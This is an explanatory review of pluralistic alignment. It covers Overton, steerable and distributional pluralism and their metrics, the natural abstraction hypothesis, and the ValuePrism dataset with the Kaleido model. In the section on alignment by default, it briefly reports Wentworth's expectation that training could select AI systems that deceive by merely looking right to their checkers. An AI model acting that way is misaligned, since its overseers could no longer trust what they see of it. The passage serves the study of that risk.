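# Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism as tests of how language models represent human values

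## Three ways a language model can reflect disagreement about values

Pluralistic alignment is the study of how AI systems should handle people's disagreements about values. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, and much of it has assumed, for simplicity, that everyone has the same values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, dropped that assumption and distinguished three ways a language model can reflect disagreement. It can lay out the range of reasonable answers to a question (Overton pluralism), answer faithfully from a requested perspective (steerable pluralism), or give each answer about as often as people in a specified population do (distributional pluralism). A model can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

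### Language models as distributions over answers

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, draws one, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a distribution over complete replies, and each reply is a single draw from it, so a person who asks the same question ten times may get several different answers.

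Researchers can measure that distribution in more than one way. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, the answers it produces as text, and the percentages it produces when prompted for them directly. These methods give different results, and a model may estimate a group's percentages fairly accurately without answering in those proportions.

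In the first of two stages of building a language model, developers train it only to predict text, which produces a base model. If the training text contains many people's answers to a question, the model predicts best by giving each answer in proportion to its frequency. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, treats this as a reason to study pluralism in language models in particular, because predicting many people's writing requires modelling many perspectives. However, base models are awkward to use. When Sorensen tested them on 22 generation tasks with checkable outputs, fewer than 20 percent of their outputs were valid if the prompt described the task but gave no examples.

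Post-training is the second stage, which turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example answers. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a scoring rule gives each reply a reward, and an update makes high-reward replies more likely. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity that this training maximises as

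average of r(x, y)/c − KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where r is the reward, c is a scaling constant and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Because the second term penalises large moves, they describe post-training as redistributing probability among replies that the model could already produce. In one of their experiments the reward was all or nothing, for reproducing a particular film quotation. A model that began with about a 3.5 percent chance of producing the quotation learned to do so reliably, and a smaller one that began at about 0.5 percent never learned. Rewards that give partial credit can get around this obstacle.

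How a model answers contested questions depends a great deal on the reward used to train it. Developers commonly derive that reward from pooled human ratings, which pushes the model towards an average preference. Sorensen and colleagues object that this treats differences between people as noise. Across 15 tasks, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that base models gave the most varied outputs and fully post-trained models the least varied, while quality rose. There is also evidence that post-training makes a model's answers match those of survey populations less closely.

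### The definitions and their limits

In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public regards as acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues adapt the term to a single query. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window for a query x is then the set

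W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x). The output may be a set of replies, or one reply that brings them together. Since the definition requires equality, a model fails by leaving out a reasonable answer and also by adding an unreasonable one. The obvious use is advice, where a model that picks one defensible answer, perhaps a different one each time, can sway a user's judgment for no good reason.

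The window of reasonable answers is easier to define than to draw. One method the authors propose is to survey people, cluster their answers and keep the clusters that enough people regard as reasonable, with further exclusions for safety. They concede that a badly drawn window leads to false balance, in which a weak position is presented as equal to a strong one. Stating how much support each answer has would help, though in 2024 they judged that models did this poorly. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, worry that any boundary may silence marginalised views outside it. Requiring more support for an answer reduces the risk of false balance but increases the risk of silencing marginalised views, so no threshold removes both.

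Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, ask who is supposed to find an answer reasonable. They also dislike presenting opinions as a list, because it leaves out the social positions that produce them. A clinician, a hospital administrator and a patient advocate disagree partly because they have different obligations, and a reader who sees three anonymous opinions can't tell that.

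Steerable pluralism adds a second input, an attribute that the response should reflect. Let A be a set of such attributes, which might be particular values, schools of philosophy or cultures. Given a query x and an attribute a from A, the model produces a response M(x, a). The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if this response faithfully reflects a, meaning that it is consistent with a or follows from it. The main application is customisation, and others include creative writing and simulated debate. The test can be stricter for some attributes than for others, because an ethical theory may allow only one answer to a dilemma, while the members of a nation will usually disagree about it.

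Because of that difference, steering a model to a broadly defined attribute can produce a stereotype instead of reflecting the varied people who share it. This is the main limitation that Sorensen and colleagues concede. They also accept that somebody has to decide which attributes to allow, and that this choice can be as arbitrary as deciding which answers are reasonable. Ziems and colleagues point out that a model steered to its user's own values may become an echo chamber. Ratto and colleagues argue that ordinary steering is a form of control, which suits a user whose values are settled but does little for several parties who still have to negotiate. They propose having software agents in different roles exchange and criticise arguments, but they have not yet tested this.

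A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a group of people if it gives each possible response to a prompt as often as the group does. In an example from Ziems and colleagues, if 70 percent of a population holds an opinion, the model should express it 70 percent of the time. This property is useful for piloting a survey or simulating a population, but unsuitable for a customer-support system, where the same request should get the same treatment.

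"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" acknowledges three problems with distributional pluralism. A harmful opinion that is common in the target population G will be common in the output, unless unreasonable answers are filtered out. For many open-ended questions, nobody has collected response frequencies. Someone also has to choose G, and there is no obvious choice for a general-purpose assistant. Ratto and colleagues add that structural inequalities shape the distribution of opinion in a society, so a model that copies the distribution may also copy the resulting exclusions.

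*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) later extended these ideas beyond values to any task with many valid outputs. It separates covering the valid outputs from matching a target distribution, because only matching requires knowing how often each output should appear. It also defines a narrower kind of steering, in-context steerability, as a model's ability to let new information in the prompt override its prior expectations. Predicting one person's judgments from a few examples requires this ability, whereas a prompt to translate a sentence draws on an ability the model already has. The paper reports that current post-training can weaken in-context steerability.

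### One question under three tests

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. It gives three positions: expand broadly (A), expand with exemptions (B), or keep current access (C). Suppose that 60 percent of residents choose A, 30 percent B and 10 percent C, and that all three answers are reasonable.

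An evaluator can test for Overton pluralism by computing coverage, the share of all supported views that the reply includes. A reply that mentions A and B has a coverage of 2/3, even though 90 percent of residents hold one of those two views. Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of views in the reply that people support. The validity of this reply is 2/2, or 1. If the reply also included a view that nobody supports, coverage would stay at 2/3 but validity would fall to 2/3. Coverage alone would not penalise a model for adding unsupported views.

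For distributional pluralism a common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Suppose a model answers A 90 percent of the time, B 10 percent and C never. Its distance from the residents is ½(0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3, so 30 percentage points of probability are on the wrong answers. A second model that answers A 30 percent of the time, B 60 percent and C 10 percent is also at a distance of 0.3. It turns the majority answer into a minority one, but it still gives answer C, which the first model never does. Because the distance measures only the size of an error, Wu and Bodhwani recommend a separate check for answers that people hold and the model never gives.

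A model can be steered toward a value or a group. If the condition is a value, such as giving priority to access for people with limited mobility, a judge has to decide whether the reply follows from it. If the condition is a group, the evaluator can compare the model's answers with the group's own. Suppose residents with limited mobility split 20, 60 and 20 percent among three answers, and a model splits 60, 30 and 10 percent by default, a distance of 0.4. When the model is told to answer as a member of this group, its split changes to 0, 20 and 80 percent. Its answers have moved a lot, but the distance has increased to 0.6. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish such movement from fidelity, which is agreement with independent evidence about the target. They measure fidelity for groups as the reduction in distance after steering, which is −0.2 in this example.

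Three more hypothetical models show how the results can come apart.

| Model's behaviour | Coverage of one reply | TV distance from residents | Faithful to a requested perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all three views; always picks A if it must choose one | 3/3 | 0.4 | No |
| Gives one answer, drawn in the proportions 60/30/10, whatever the instruction | 1/3 | 0 | No |
| Gives A by default; reflects any requested perspective faithfully | 1/3 | 0.4 | Yes |

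The separation is only partial, because the Overton definition also allows a set of replies. Someone who drew many replies from the second model would eventually collect all three views, but ten draws would miss C about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Sorensen and colleagues say that one model may be unable to satisfy every definition, and that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict.

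Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found a real case in models that are now several generations old. They put 434 short controversial questions to the base version of Meta's Llama 2 and to its post-trained chat version. They drew five replies per question and had GPT-4 label each one "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side, and the side varied more from reply to reply. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and did so consistently, in replies about eleven times as long. Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism. The evidence for the increase in Overton pluralism is better, because a "both" label is a fair sign of coverage when a question has two sides, though it would be a crude one for the car-free streets. The evidence for the drop in distributional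 pluralism is that the replies became less varied. But less varied replies don't necessarily match G less closely, and the experiment had no population whose proportions could be compared with the model's.

### Whose judgments decide

Sorensen and colleagues also define three types of benchmark, or standard test, with more than one objective. A multi-objective benchmark reports a model's score on each objective separately, and places one model above another outright only if the first is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A trade-off steerable benchmark measures whether a single model can shift between weightings of the objectives at the time of use. A jury-pluralistic benchmark estimates how each member of a chosen panel would rate a reply, then combines the ratings by an explicit rule, ranging from the plain average to the lowest rating. The second and third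 types assume that one can trade values off on a common scale. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that many philosophers who believe in a plurality of values deny this.

A jury's verdict depends on who sits on it, and the other tests also depend, less visibly, on whose judgments they use. Wu and Bodhwani therefore classify claims of pluralism on two layers, the objective (Overton, steerable or distributional) and the human reference, or reference population, meaning the people whose recorded judgments determine whether the model passes. The reference may be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup defined by social or demographic attributes. They treat personalising a model to one user as separate from all three, because predicting what one person prefers does not show that the model represents disagreement among many.

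The argument for the second layer is that a model can match a population overall while badly misrepresenting the groups within it. For example, two groups of equal size might answer a question with two options, with 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second choosing answer A. A model reverses the groups, giving A 20 percent of the time for the first and 80 percent for the second. Over the whole population, both the people and the model choose A 50 percent of the time, so the total variation distance between them is zero. Within each group it is 0.6. Using ever finer groups does not generally solve this, because each division leaves fewer respondents per group and makes the target distribution less certain.

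Wu and Bodhwani applied the scheme to 70 works on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring topics. Only 29 specified both an objective and an empirical human reference clearly enough to classify. Some fit more than one category, so there are 38 entries: 4 for Overton pluralism, 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional. These counts come from one selection under strict criteria, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against reading them as a census of the field. All four Overton entries treat a population as a whole. A researcher could instead ask several groups which views on a question they consider defensible and score a model's replies against each group's list, but no eligible study in the survey had done so.

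## What steering success could show about how values are represented

The measures described so far compare a model's answers with people's answers. They don't show how the model arrives at its answers, or whether it represents people's values at all. Steering gives more direct evidence about this than coverage or proportions do, because one model has to answer the same question differently for different groups. If it can do that for many groups that disagree sharply, it may have learned a general description of what people value and where they differ. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect such a description.

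### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction is a summary that drops most of the detail about something and keeps what is useful for prediction. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, stated the natural abstraction hypothesis in three parts in episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022). The first is that many different minds learning about the same physical world will arrive at roughly the same abstractions. The second is that humans mostly use these abstractions too, and the third is that the abstractions come mostly from information that stays relevant far from its source.

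Wentworth's standard example, which he repeats in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their velocities, so after a short time almost nothing an observer knew about individual molecules helps with prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful. This is true for any observer, whether human, alien or superintelligent, because it results from how the gas behaves.

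*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of this research, separates the universality hypothesis, that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, from a mathematical proposal about what those abstractions are. Experiments on language models mainly provide evidence about universality. The mathematics is more developed for physical systems than for minds, and at the end of 2025 Wentworth said that how a neural network stores the structure of its environment was a wide-open question. The theory therefore can't yet specify what a concept such as fairness should look like inside a language model.

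### Alignment by default

Wentworth applied the idea to values in *Alignment By Default* (2020). The argument starts from an imaginary model that simulates every molecule of a group of people. The model could predict anything those people would do, so their values are somewhere in it, but nobody could say where. Finding them requires an embedding, a specification of which part of the model corresponds to the values, and predictive power alone does not provide one.

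The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet networks trained only to predict often contain something simple that responds to trees, such as one neuron or one direction in the space of their internal activity. Wentworth explains that a real network cannot pass around enormous amounts of detail, so it has to work with summaries, and "tree" and "human" are both good ones. Values are part of the information in the "human" summary, roughly as branching patterns are part of the information in the "tree" summary. On these grounds he gave about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

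The last step is later training on human feedback, which is only a proxy for what people want. A system that already contains a simple model of human values could score well by using it, and might do so instead of learning the quirks of how developers collected the feedback. This requires data good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal the collection process, and there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions. Wentworth put the chance of this step succeeding at 10 to 20 percent if the system contains such a model, and the chance of the whole path succeeding at about 10 percent. The main failure he expected was deception, because trial and error can select systems that merely look right to the people checking them.

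He has since narrowed the claim. He says the essay did a poor job of distinguishing human values from their inputs, meaning the things that people care about. He endorses the claim that the inputs are natural abstractions, and later raised his probability for it to at least 85 percent. He is agnostic on whether "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction. The claim about inputs is easier to believe because, as he told AXRP, people care about trees and windows and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields.

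In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth doubts whether human values are "A Thing at all". He also distinguishes what people value from goodness. He identifies the first with the pull people feel when they imagine something, and the second with the messages they pass on about what others should value. The distinction matters for language models because their training text is full of such messages, and a survey answer may repeat one. A model could predict a group's survey answers perfectly by learning what its members say they value.

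### Why disagreement between groups matters

Wentworth has said that arguments from wide cultural differences are the main ones that make him doubt that human values are a natural abstraction. If cultures want incompatible things, there may be no single set of "human values" for a network to learn. But people can disagree about how much liberty to give up for security only if they have both concepts, so this kind of disagreement fits the narrower claim about inputs quite well.

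A toy model makes the difference more precise. Let v_i(y) be how much an answer y promotes value i, and let w_gi be the weight that group g gives to that value. The group's support for the answer is

support_g(y) = Σ w_gi · v_i(y)

Suppose that letting police search phones without a warrant scores −1 on liberty and +1 on security. A group that gives liberty a weight of 0.3 and security 0.7 supports the policy at 0.4, while a group with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 opposes it at −0.2. A night curfew that scores −0.5 on liberty and +1 on security gets 0.55 from the security-minded group and 0.1 from the liberty-minded one. Anyone who knows the weights can predict, without asking the liberty-minded group, that it will oppose the searches and mildly accept the curfew. This works because both groups agree on how each policy affects liberty and security. If they disagree about that too, an observer has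 to learn each group's outlook separately.

Limited capacity somewhat favours learning the shared version, since one description of the values plus a short list of weights per group takes less room than a full description of every group. Survey data from people also give the shared version some support. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) clustered respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey, by their scores on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The respondents formed one densely connected cloud, and countries differed in their mix of five types of people. One type, the "Dynamic Challenger", scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up about 10.5 percent of respondents. However, the researchers scored everyone on the same ten values, so their method could not have revealed a group that organises its values differently.

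Language models might also share a structure that isn't fully natural in Wentworth's sense. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) argues that learners converge when they have similar data and face similar pressures, and that the agreement can break when either changes. Aliens might well discover arithmetic on their own, but they would learn about money and promises only by studying Earth. The essay gives the example of an image classifier that agrees with people about ordinary photographs of apples but labels one a toaster after a barely visible change to the pixels. Concepts of goodness might agree just as superficially and diverge under strong optimisation. Because language models learn from similar text by similar methods, both this hypothesis and Wentworth's predict that the models will agree with one another, so their agreement can't show which hypothesis is right.

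Researchers disagree about whether current models have learned a natural abstraction of good. In *Dialogue* (2026), a published debate, the researcher davidad argues that the leading models did so somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. His opponent replies that neither humans nor models have found such an abstraction, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. Davidad does not think question-and-answer benchmarks capture the abstraction at all, so a high steering score would be weak evidence even for his own position.

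### Four senses of "represents"

The claim that a model represents a group's values can mean at least four things. It can mean that the model's answers match the group's, or that someone can decode the values from the model's internal activity. It can also mean that the values have a causal effect, so that changing the internal activity changes the answers in the corresponding way. Finally, it can mean that the model uses the values by default, when nobody has asked for any perspective.

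Researchers usually test whether a property is decodable by training a probe, a small classifier, to recover it from a model's internal activity. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) applied probes to language models, some of which were trained on control data where a linguistic property didn't help with the task. The probes recovered the property about as well from these models as from the others. A value could likewise be decodable without influencing the model's answers.

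To test for a causal effect, researchers have to intervene. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on abstract descriptions of ten values and found that, across six open models, the same probes detected those values in concrete stories and in reasoning about decisions. Altering the corresponding internal activity shifted the models' concrete judgments and decisions but not their interpretations of the abstract values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the abstract values act as stable anchors. The abstract interpretations may instead depend on activity that the intervention did not reach.

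Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets a higher standard that combines information with use. An internal state R represents a feature z if it meets four conditions. R has to carry information about z, which means that

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) > 0

where H is entropy, the average surprise at the value of a variable. The system must be able to exploit that information, and exploiting it must enable behaviour towards z that survives small changes in circumstances. Finally, R must play a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto meets all four conditions for the city's streets when someone navigates by it. It also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because nobody's behaviour towards the ink depends on the map.

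The behaviour does not have to be successful. A map still represents the streets even if someone consistently misreads it and gets lost. Similarly, a model might represent a group's priorities accurately but exaggerate them whenever it answers, so poor steering does not prove that the representation is missing. Yetman's conditions also do not require the model to use the representation by default.

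### The inference in four premises

No single author sets out the whole inference from successful steering to a shared, usable representation of values. It can be reconstructed from four premises:

1. Asked for a group's values, the model moves toward what the group really answers.
2. It could not do so without an internal model of that group's values.
3. The models of different groups share one structure.
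4. The model could also use what it represents to guide its own conduct.

The alternative to the first premise is that steering changes a model's answers without making them match the group's, as in the car-free streets example. Even a shift toward the group's answers can mislead. Suppose a model answers yes 90 percent of the time by default, while 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another say yes. If any instruction to take a perspective lowers the model's rate to 55 percent, it ends up 5 points from each group without distinguishing them. Evaluators therefore need to check that naming one group in the prompt brings the model's answers closer to that group's than naming the other group does.

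Faithful answers might also come from memorised survey results or from words that often occur near a group's name. Yetman discusses the general version of this objection, that language models are look-up tables. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give 13 × 12, so the way to test whether a model is a look-up table is to give it inputs that were not in its training data. Yetman describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on move sequences from the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the game tree. On games drawn from the whole tree, 99.98 percent of the model's moves were legal.

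In another experiment, researchers gave a language model 60 examples of colour codes paired with names, after changing every pairing in a way that preserved the relations between colours. For colours from an unseen part of the spectrum, the model's top three answers included the right name 36 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the true pairings and 13 percent for random ones. An equivalent test for values would use an invented society whose priorities match no published survey.

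Success on new inputs would rule out a simple lookup table, but it would not show that the model tracks values. One of Yetman's examples is a translation program that groups words by their letter pairs and handles the unseen word "kitty" correctly because it resembles "kitten". Yetman counts this as representation, but the program represents the spelling of words, not their meaning.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested for a similar problem with values. They showed models a user's past choices, in which a value always went together with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose formally worded options that avoid harm over informally worded options that promote justice. They swapped the language styles and asked which option the user would choose. On average, the nine models followed the value 30 percent of the time, compared with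 the 50 percent expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicit instructions to go by the value raised the scores, but they remained below chance.

The past choices fit either rule, so choosing by style is not a logical error. Inferring a value from examples is also a different task from answering for a named group. Still, these models relied on the surface feature when both cues were available, so a steering test needs questions where the two cues lead to different answers.

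On the third premise, a model could steer faithfully to ten groups using an unrelated internal model of each. Even high accuracy on every group cannot rule this out. The relevant evidence is transfer, meaning that what the model has learned about some groups helps it predict others.

The alternative to the fourth premise is that a model knows a value without adopting it. A campaign manager may predict an opponent's voters very well and share none of their values. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguishes three things an AI might do: understand human values, tell people on request which outcomes are good or bad, and care about the good ones. He argued that GPT-4 already did the second well, and that this mattered because people could use such a model as an explicit, if imperfect, function for judging outcomes. He did not claim that GPT-4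 cared about good outcomes. He was answering researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long held that getting an AI to care is the harder part.

Steering success fits the first two of Barnett's abilities but gives little evidence that the model cares about the values. If a model answers faithfully for groups with opposed values, it can't have adopted them all. The premise is only that the representation *could* guide conduct, a possibility Wentworth put at 10 to 20 percent. To test whether it does, researchers need to look at the model's default behaviour, ideally where following the value means giving something up.

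### What three hypotheses predict

Three hypotheses about the model's internals could each explain some success at steering. The model may have one value space and give each group its own priorities within it. It may have a separate value system for each group it has learned about. Or it may rely on surface association, producing the words and opinions that usually accompany a group's name. The hypotheses' predictions, which are this report's own analysis, differ on four points.

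| | One value space, group-specific priorities | Many separate value systems | Surface association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen questions | Accurate when the question involves familiar values, even in unfamiliar wording | Accurate for groups the model has learned well | Accurate only when the wording resembles familiar material |
| Unseen groups | Accurate from a short account of the group's priorities | Poor, or borrowed from the nearest known group | Follows stereotypes attached to words in the description |
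| Correlations between answers | Follow the same underlying values in every group | Can follow a different pattern in each group | Follow shared words and topics |
| Internal directions | One direction per value works across groups | A direction found for one group fails for others | Directions track names or phrasing and fail on paraphrases |

Testing on unseen questions is a good way to detect surface association but a poor way to separate the other two hypotheses, because a language model with a complete representation of a single group could also answer new questions about that group. Testing on unseen groups separates them better, but it is hard to make sure a group is unseen, since a large model's training text may contain some account of almost any population. An invented group avoids this problem, but it has no members whose answers could serve as a reference, so the evaluator has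 to derive the right answers from the group's stated priorities.

Correlations between values in a model's answers should be compared with human data. If people who value tradition also tend to value security in one country but not in another, a faithful model should reproduce that difference. A model may show the same pattern for every country simply because it tends to agree with every statement, for example. To test whether a model uses the same internal direction for different groups, researchers can find the direction for a value while the model answers for one group, then apply it while the model answers for another. If the answers shift as the value predicts, the model uses at least that part of the mechanism for both groups.

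A model may combine all three. It might use general priorities for most questions, a memorised poll for a famous national controversy, and stereotypes for a group that rarely appears in its training text. A single average score over questions and groups would hide this, so the results have to be broken down by how familiar each question and group is likely to be to the model.

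## Situations annotated with values: ValuePrism and Kaleido

To predict how a group will judge an action based on the group's priorities, a model has to know which values the action involves and whether each counts for or against it. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues tested how well language models can supply this information in *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023). They built ValuePrism, a dataset that links 31,000 situations to 218,000 values, rights and duties, and used it to train a model, Kaleido. People wrote the situations, but GPT-4 wrote the values, rights and duties, which limits what the dataset can show about human disagreement.

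### Building ValuePrism

The situations come from the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that gave a moral judgment on whatever users typed in. Sorensen and colleagues started with 1.3 million of these entries. They used a smaller language model to remove entries that did not describe an action or had no bearing on morality, and they limited toxic and sexual content to about 5 percent. The remaining situations range from calling your dad on his birthday to killing a potato to save a frog. The largest cluster contains 732 situations about stealing bread to relieve hunger. The dataset therefore samples what people ask a moral AI, which may differ a lot from the decisions they face.

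GPT-4 then listed three kinds of consideration for each situation. Values are goods or ideals that people pursue, such as happiness or justice. Rights are claims that individuals have against others or society, and duties are obligations. For each item GPT-4 wrote a short explanation and chose a valence, a label for whether the item supports the action, opposes it, or could do either depending on the context. It was prompted to include every value that people might hold, even opposing ones, but did not have to decide which should prevail. This produced 97,700 values, 49,000 rights and 71,600 duties, about seven items per situation. Only about 4,200 of the values are distinct, so each appears 23 times on average.

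One of the situations is telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. Honesty is relevant and opposes the lie. The explanation given is that someone who values honesty may do better to tell the truth even if it hurts. The friend's well-being is also relevant and supports the lie. Economic well-being matters to many people but is irrelevant here. Two people could accept all these annotations and still disagree about the lie, because the annotations don't rank honesty against the friend's well-being. In terms of the toy model of group priorities, ValuePrism contains a rough version of the effects v_i(y) but nothing corresponding to the weights w_gi.

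### Checking the annotations with people

Crowdworkers checked 10 percent of the dataset, three to each situation. All three judged an item good 91 percent of the time and its valence correct 87 percent of the time. "Good" meant relevant, sensible and reasonable, and the crowdworkers were asked to accept an item they disagreed with if someone else could find it reasonable. They could also add anything GPT-4 had missed, and did so 0.35 percent of the time.

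These figures show that most of the text is acceptable, but they are poor evidence about which items are wrong. Individual raters accepted 97 percent of the items. If each rater had rejected 3 percent at random, all three would still have accepted about 91 percent of the items (0.97 cubed). Chance-corrected agreement between the raters was only 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sorensen and colleagues correctly point out that this measure is known to be low when nearly all ratings are the same, but the low score also means that the raters seldom rejected the same items.

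A separate survey of 613 people in the United States collected 31,000 responses to 683 items from 100 of the situations. The participants had varied backgrounds, and recruitment included an effort to reach marginalised groups. They stated whether they themselves agreed with each item and whether any perspective was missing. On average they agreed with 81 percent of the items, and they reported a missing perspective 30 percent of the time. Many of those reports said only "yes" or made a point that did not fit into values, rights and duties, so the 30 percent probably overstates what GPT-4 left out. The crowdworkers' figure of 0.35 percent is probably too low, since leaving the box empty took no effort.

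After correcting for the number of tests, Sorensen and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups, either in agreement or in reports of missing perspectives. This does not establish that the groups agree, because some were very small, with only three Hindu and two Muslim participants. Nobody from outside the United States took part. An average over hundreds of items can also hide differences that run in opposite directions. For example, 11 of 14 liberals but none of three conservatives agreed that redistributing rich people's land to the poor may lead to more efficient land use. On another item, eight of nine conservatives but only four of 16 liberals agreed that giving people things for free may undermine personal responsibility.

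The researchers picked these items because they had the widest gaps, and with so few people per item, some of the gaps may be due to chance. If the gaps are real, liberals and conservatives sometimes disagree about how an action affects a value, contrary to the toy model's assumption.

### How Kaleido reaches a verdict

Kaleido is a version of Flan-T5, an open language model from Google, trained further on ValuePrism. It comes in five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It learned four tasks. Given a situation, it generates a value, right or duty. Given a situation and one of these items, it estimates whether the item is relevant, predicts its valence and writes an explanation. To produce a full list, it generates 100 candidates, then removes near-duplicates and items with low relevance.

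Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the relevance score is closer to the probability that GPT-4 would mention an item than to the item's moral importance. This is because the relevant examples in training were items that GPT-4 had listed for a situation, and the irrelevant ones were items it had listed for other situations.

Kaleido can also turn a list into a verdict on an action a:

verdict(a) = Σ R(v, a) · V(v, a)

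Here R(v, a) is the relevance of item v and V(v, a) is its valence, expressed as the probabilities that v supports the action, opposes it or could do either. The sum runs over all the items on the list. Suppose Kaleido gives these scores, which are invented for illustration, to the lie that protects a friend's feelings:

| Item | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
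| Friend's well-being | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Trust | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The total for "supports" is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.735. The same calculation gives 1.19 for "opposes" and 0.275 for "either". These totals are 33, 54 and 13 percent of the sum of all three, so the verdict is against the lie.

A user who does not want honesty to count can set its weight to zero. The totals become 0.69, 0.38 and 0.23, or 53, 29 and 18 percent, and the verdict favours the lie. This form of steering is simple and unusually transparent, because the user can see which item changed the result. But the user has to supply the weight, because the formula otherwise treats relevance as importance.

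The formula also counts a consideration twice if it appears under two names. Kaleido checks for repeats within values, rights and duties separately, but does not compare a value with a duty. For the situation "gambling with my boss", it listed the value of professionalism and the duty to maintain a professional relationship with your boss, both as opposing the gambling. If a duty to be truthful were added to the list for the lie, with the same scores as honesty, setting honesty to zero would only restore the original verdict of 54 percent against.

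Such repeats are common in the training data. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, compared the items within each of ValuePrism's 31,028 situations and found at least one redundant item in 16,123 of them. They attribute this partly to the framework, because values, rights and duties overlap. A single theft can violate the value of respect for property, the owner's right to it and the thief's duty not to steal.

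### Tests against people and other datasets

Sorensen and colleagues asked people to compare Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's on 200 new situations. People preferred the largest version's lists 58 percent of the time, and favoured them more strongly on coverage (71 percent) and accuracy (63 percent). Length explains part of this preference. Kaleido's lists averaged 8.3 items and GPT-4's 7.0, and when the researchers limited a smaller version to five items, people preferred its lists 39 percent of the time. The relevance filter also seems to help by removing items that people find unhelpful, since people preferred lists of about 11 items in 58 percent of comparisons with the filter and 52 percent without it.

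Kaleido's relevance scores match human judgment only loosely. The researchers collected 18 judgments on each of 700 items and compared the share of people who called an item relevant with Kaleido's score. The correlations were between 0.25 and 0.31 for the five model sizes, so the scores account for only 6 to 10 percent of the variation in that share. The largest model had the lowest correlation. The correlations may be low partly because people called nearly all the items relevant, which left little variation to predict.

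The scores change sensibly when the situation changes. Health is hardly relevant to "Leticia kisses Marco", but if Marco is sick, it becomes relevant and counts against the kiss. Consent could support or oppose the kiss, but it opposes it if Marco does not agree. The researchers also wrote ten plainly bad actions, such as genocide, and ten plainly good ones. Kaleido listed nothing in favour of the bad actions and nothing against the good ones, which is limited evidence that it avoids false balance.

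In a harder test, Sorensen and colleagues gave Kaleido moral questions in a form absent from its training data. The questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark of crowdsourced judgments about justice, duties, virtues, utility and everyday morality, and the researchers translated them into Kaleido's own tasks. To test whether a character trait fits a scenario, for example, they asked whether the trait was a relevant value. The three-billion-parameter version averaged 43.7 percent, compared with 40.6 percent for the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which was given a few examples first, and 24.2 percent for guessing. Kaleido did much better than ChatGPT on utility (76.5 against 59.4 percent) but worse on everyday morality (71.5 against 80.3 percent). The researchers tried up to ten phrasings for each kind of question and kept the one that did best on 1,000 training examples, so the comparison slightly favors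 Kaleido.

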